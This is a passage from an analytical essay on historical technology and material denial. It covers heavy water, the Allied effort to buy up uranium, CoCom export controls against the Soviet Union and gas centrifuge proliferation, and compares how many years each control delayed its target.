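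India is the clearest case of smuggling. In 1983 a Boeing 707 left Oslo with about 15 tons of heavy water that Norway had approved for sale to West Germany. It landed in Basel, took on another 6.6 tons from the Soviet Union and flew to Bombay the same day. The Wisconsin Project's *Germanys Heavy Water Laundry* (2017) traces the deal to companies run by the German dealer Alfred Hempel. Norsk Hydro said it learned of the diversion only from the press in 1988. The Wisconsin Project reports that another 12.5 tons, sold to Romania in 1986, went to India.

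The Indian nuclear scientist P. K. Iyengar called the charge absurd. He said in Down To Earth's *Absurd charge* that India had had plenty of heavy water at the time and now had a surplus of 500 tonnes. But a later surplus does not show what India needed in 1983, and heavy water under inspection would not have helped a reactor that India wanted to keep free of inspectors.

Norway announced in November 1988 that it would end heavy-water exports. The new law would allow only tiny amounts to leave the country for research, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1989). Norsk Hydro had closed its production at Rjukan the same year, so the ban cost the company little. Yet the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid found that heavy water worth almost 70 million kroner left the country between 1988 and 2004. Heavy water also lasts a long time, and the reactors at Dimona and in France had already been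 running for two decades when Norway tightened its rules.

### The attempt to buy the world's uranium

In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy the rights to as much of the world's uranium as possible, both to supply their own bombs and to keep the ore from everyone else, above all the Soviet Union. Groves ran the effort, and his staff searched tens of thousands of documents for signs of ore and compiled information on more than 50 countries. To hide the spending from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014).

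The Trust's greatest success was an exclusive claim to the output of Shinkolobwe, an exceptionally rich mine in the Belgian Congo. Brazil and the Netherlands also agreed to keep their supplies from the Soviet Union. On 3 December 1945, Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, set out what the Trust's group of countries controlled:

| Uranium deposits | Trust countries | Others |
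|---|---|---|
| In countries already producing | 97% of output | 3% |
| Large, lower-grade, ready for early development | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
| Large, low-grade, ten years or more ahead, at any cost | 35% (United States, India) | 65% (Soviet Union, Argentina) |

The near-monopoly therefore covered only ore that somebody was already mining. Groves knew this and wrote that complete control was impossible. He nonetheless judged Soviet deposits far inferior and thought the Soviet Union could probably not exploit them "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". Stalin's government more or less disregarded those costs, sending geologists across the country and investing heavily in remote deposits in Central Asia. While those mines were under construction, it got most of its ore from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, neither of which appears in Groves's letter. By 1948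 the Soviet Union had enough uranium for an industrial programme.

Groves's percentages were also the wrong measure. He assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, so a rival that could find that much would have enough even if the other side owned all the rest.

Some uranium had reached the Soviet Union from the United States before the Trust existed. A State Department letter in the House Un-American Activities Committee's *Shipment of Atomic Material* (1950) refers to a 1943 shipment of black uranium oxide, which the department traced to the records of the wartime aid programme.

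Ore was only part of Groves's reason for confidence. He had asked American industrialists how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb, and their answers reassured him. In June 1948 he told readers of the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union would need at least a decade, even if the United States had sent it every blueprint on the day Japan surrendered. One plant at Oak Ridge had needed 12,000 construction drawings, according to War on the Rocks. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the surrender.

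The 1949 test shocked American intelligence, as Houghton describes in a dissertation on the subject. Nobody in the West had known how much uranium Soviet mines were producing, and the governments trying to deny the Soviets uranium had underestimated their programme. The British had also known little about the German reactor, but in that case the attackers overestimated the programme. Buying up the visible supply of uranium may have made it easier to underestimate the Soviets, because the Trust could count only the ore it controlled.

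How much time the Trust gained is very uncertain. A uranium shortage held up Soviet physicists early on, but it began before the Trust bought anything. The Trust gained at most the four years to 1948, and probably a good deal less. It may have hurt friendly countries more than the Soviet Union. Goldschmidt calls the purchases and the accompanying secrecy the first comprehensive policy against the spread of nuclear weapons, and France was among the countries that had to work around it.

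### CoCom and Soviet technology

In 1949 the United States and its allies began coordinating controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), based in Paris. CoCom had no founding treaty, which governments that disliked being seen to restrict trade preferred. Its lists covered goods with both civilian and military uses, including computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. It lasted until 1994, making it the longest test of technology denial on record.

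In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno find that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list of militarily important goods. It also helped that the United States and its closest allies made most of the advanced technology, that they all faced the same military threat, and that trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of any member's total.

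Discipline weakened in the 1970s as relations with Moscow improved, and members asked for thousands of exceptions a year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance. Other governments noticed the sale and asked for exceptions too.

The Soviet Union also stole Western technology it could not buy. In 1963 the KGB set up a department to acquire this technology, and by the early 1980s about a thousand of its officers were doing this around the world. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence had obtained about three-quarters of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had.

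In the most famous case, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s. A Leningrad shipyard used them to make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian authorities had recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and the Japanese authorities as an older model that was not on the list of controlled goods, according to Galeev and Sastry in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling similar machines.

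Despite all this leakage, the Soviet Union stayed behind in electronics. The estimates of how far behind do not agree:

- Maurice Mountain, who had run the Defense Department's export controls, wrote in 1978 that the controls contributed to an American lead of about two to five years.
- The Defense Department later put the lead in microelectronics at 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and four to six in the mid-1980s. It blamed Soviet acquisitions for the fall.

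Both estimates came from people with a stake in the controls, and neither shows how much of the lead was due to the controls. Lind and Mastanduno think the controls plausibly helped but the Soviet economy mattered more. Soviet factory managers had to meet production quotas, and installing unfamiliar equipment put those quotas at risk. Galeev and Sastry describe an archival case in which a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer.

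Chip technology advanced so fast that copying stolen designs could keep a country the same distance behind the leader indefinitely. If engineers take five years to copy a Western chip factory, the copy is five years out of date when it opens. If they then start copying a newer one, they finish five years late again.

Galeev and Sastry conclude that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes". That is fair if the aim was to preserve a Western lead, but CoCom failed if it was meant to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a dangerous military rival.

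Western export controls failed quickly where allied governments disagreed. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment that used American technology. European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and the embargo had virtually no effect on the Soviet Union.

### Controls that created competitors

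James Lewis, a longtime analyst of technology policy, is much harsher about the American record since the 1980s. Lewis, in *H200*, lists controls that he thinks damaged American industry without holding anyone back for long:

- After the Toshiba affair, the United States tightened its controls on machine tools, and American toolmakers went out of business.
- It stopped exporting satellites and their parts to China in the late 1990s. European companies developed parts of their own, and China went on improving its rockets.
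- It limited exports of encryption software until 1999, and foreign companies took business from American ones until the rules changed.
- It refused to sell Turkey drones, and Turkey built an industry that now exports them.

In the satellite example, Lind and Mastanduno report that American companies' share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005. The machine-tool example is weaker, because Lewis gives no figures and American toolmakers also had strong Japanese competitors, including Toshiba.

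Most of the list concerns lost sales rather than delay. A control can delay the buyer even if the country imposing it loses a market. Turkey did get its drones, but Lewis does not say how many years sooner it would have had them if it had bought American ones.

Lewis's example of computer chips is more relevant to delay. In the 1990s the US government set a performance threshold above which processors needed a licence. Buyers got round it by combining several processors that fell below the threshold. Ordinary chips also improved so fast that the government had to keep raising the threshold to avoid controlling products that were on sale everywhere. He says the United States hoped for decades to keep China two generations behind and failed.

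He allows a few successes, such as the design of parts for military jet engines, and attributes them to the controls having covered the know-how as much as the product. Lewis, Lind and Mastanduno therefore disagree less than they first appear to. All three doubt that controls can hold for long, and they differ mainly on whether CoCom achieved anything worthwhile while it lasted.

### Gas centrifuges

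A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a cylinder at high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. A plant repeats this step in machine after machine. The United States was trying to restrict the technology by 1954, when it stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil, according to the National Security Archive (2015).

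The United States had no monopoly on the gas centrifuge. The Soviet Union, with the help of German prisoners, had solved problems that had defeated the American project during the war. Washington learned the details from one of those prisoners, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, who fully briefed officials in 1957 after his release. By 1960 West Germany had the most advanced programme the Americans knew of. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* shows that studies that year for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a country with little industry, such as Cuba or Egypt, could build a centrifuge plant in about eight years with a more advanced country's help. The commission's staff recommended secrecy and safeguards.

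R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, examined what came of this policy by studying about 20 national programmes and interviewing technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says the technological barrier was once real but slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) quotes his explanation that the technology had stayed the same while countries' own abilities had grown.

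Kemp found only one or two programmes, Libya's and possibly Iraq's, that seem to have failed for internal reasons. They lacked the ability to run a research project. He concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons and less to what they can buy.

In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, supports Kemp's argument. Jenkins counts 20 states that built enrichment plants, 13 of them without outside help. But he points out that Kemp does not call controls useless. They force a country to solve each problem itself, which takes time, and they make high-performance machines harder to build.

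The best-known centrifuge programmes don't fit Kemp's pattern well. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how the technology went from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and from there to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Those countries relied on leaked technology, and Libya failed even with it. If most programmes managed without a leak, the leaks probably saved time rather than enabling programmes that would otherwise have been impossible.

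Kemp studied countries that had centrifuge programmes, so his evidence leaves out governments that looked at the difficulties and never began. The controls may have worked completely against those governments.

### What the long denials had in common

The table compares these cases with the end of production at Vemork. The last column gives the time from the start of the denial to the first workaround, except for microelectronics, where it gives the estimated lag. These figures are upper limits on the delay caused by the denial, because a programme would have needed some of that time anyway.

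| Input and target | Denial begins | First way round | Route | Years gained, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian heavy water, Germany | November 1943 | None before the surrender | None | 1½ |
| Heavy water, Soviet Union | By early 1943 | December 1946: graphite reactor | Substitute | Nearly 4 |
| Uranium, Soviet Union | 1944 | By 1948: ore from Eastern Europe and new Soviet mines | Second source | 4 |
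| Uranium, France | 1944 | December 1948: reactor runs on oxide hidden since 1940 | Leak (old stock) | 4 |
| Microelectronics, Soviet Union | 1949 | By the late 1970s: large-scale smuggling | Leak | A lag of 2 to 12 |
| Precision machine tools, Soviet Union | 1949 | 1970s: licensed American sale | Leak | Unknown |
| Pipeline equipment, Soviet Union | 1981 | European companies keep their contracts | Leak | Almost none |
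| Centrifuges, less industrial countries | 1954 | 1970s and 1980s: home-built machines | Second source | About 15 to 35 |

Controlling most of the supply did not keep a material from others for long. The Trust had 97 per cent of uranium output at the time but gained four years at most. Uranium is widespread, and a government willing to pay can mine low-grade ore.

The know-how needed to make an input is a better guide to how long a control will last. The longest intervals in the table belong to centrifuges and microelectronics, which were hard to make well, and the one success Lewis names is jet-engine design. But people take know-how with them when they move. German chemists took theirs to Moscow, and Zippe brought his out of the Soviet Union. In both cases the receiving country gained the benefit of years of work done elsewhere.

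How long a control lasts also depends on whether the technology keeps improving. A reactor or a basic centrifuge is a fixed goal, which a country needs to reach only once. Kemp's barrier fell because the centrifuge did not change while the rest of industry improved. Soviet chipmakers had to catch up with a new generation every few years, so when a leak closed the gap, it soon opened again. But rapid progress does not help a country whose controls rely on a fixed limit, as the American threshold for processors showed.

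The Soviet economy could explain the long lag in electronics as well as the supply controls could. The Soviet Union is the table's only case of a country cut off from a fast-moving technology for decades, and it was unusually bad at using what it obtained. No case shows how long such a denial would last against an economy that was good at using what it obtained.

Eight rows are too few to settle this, and they are hardly independent because the Soviet Union is the target in five of them. These cases were also included because people remember them. Toshiba's milling machines became a scandal because Washington found out and punished the companies, but Galeev and Sastry list other large diversions that drew no such response. Lewis set out to collect failures, and successful controls are harder to find because a programme that never starts leaves little to write about.

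A programme can end for reasons other than a lack of supplies. Norway sold Sweden 80 tons of heavy water for a reactor that was meant to make plutonium for a secret weapons programme, and Sweden cancelled the programme in 1970 even though it had the heavy water. If Norway had refused to sell, tables like this one would probably list Sweden as a success for supply denial.
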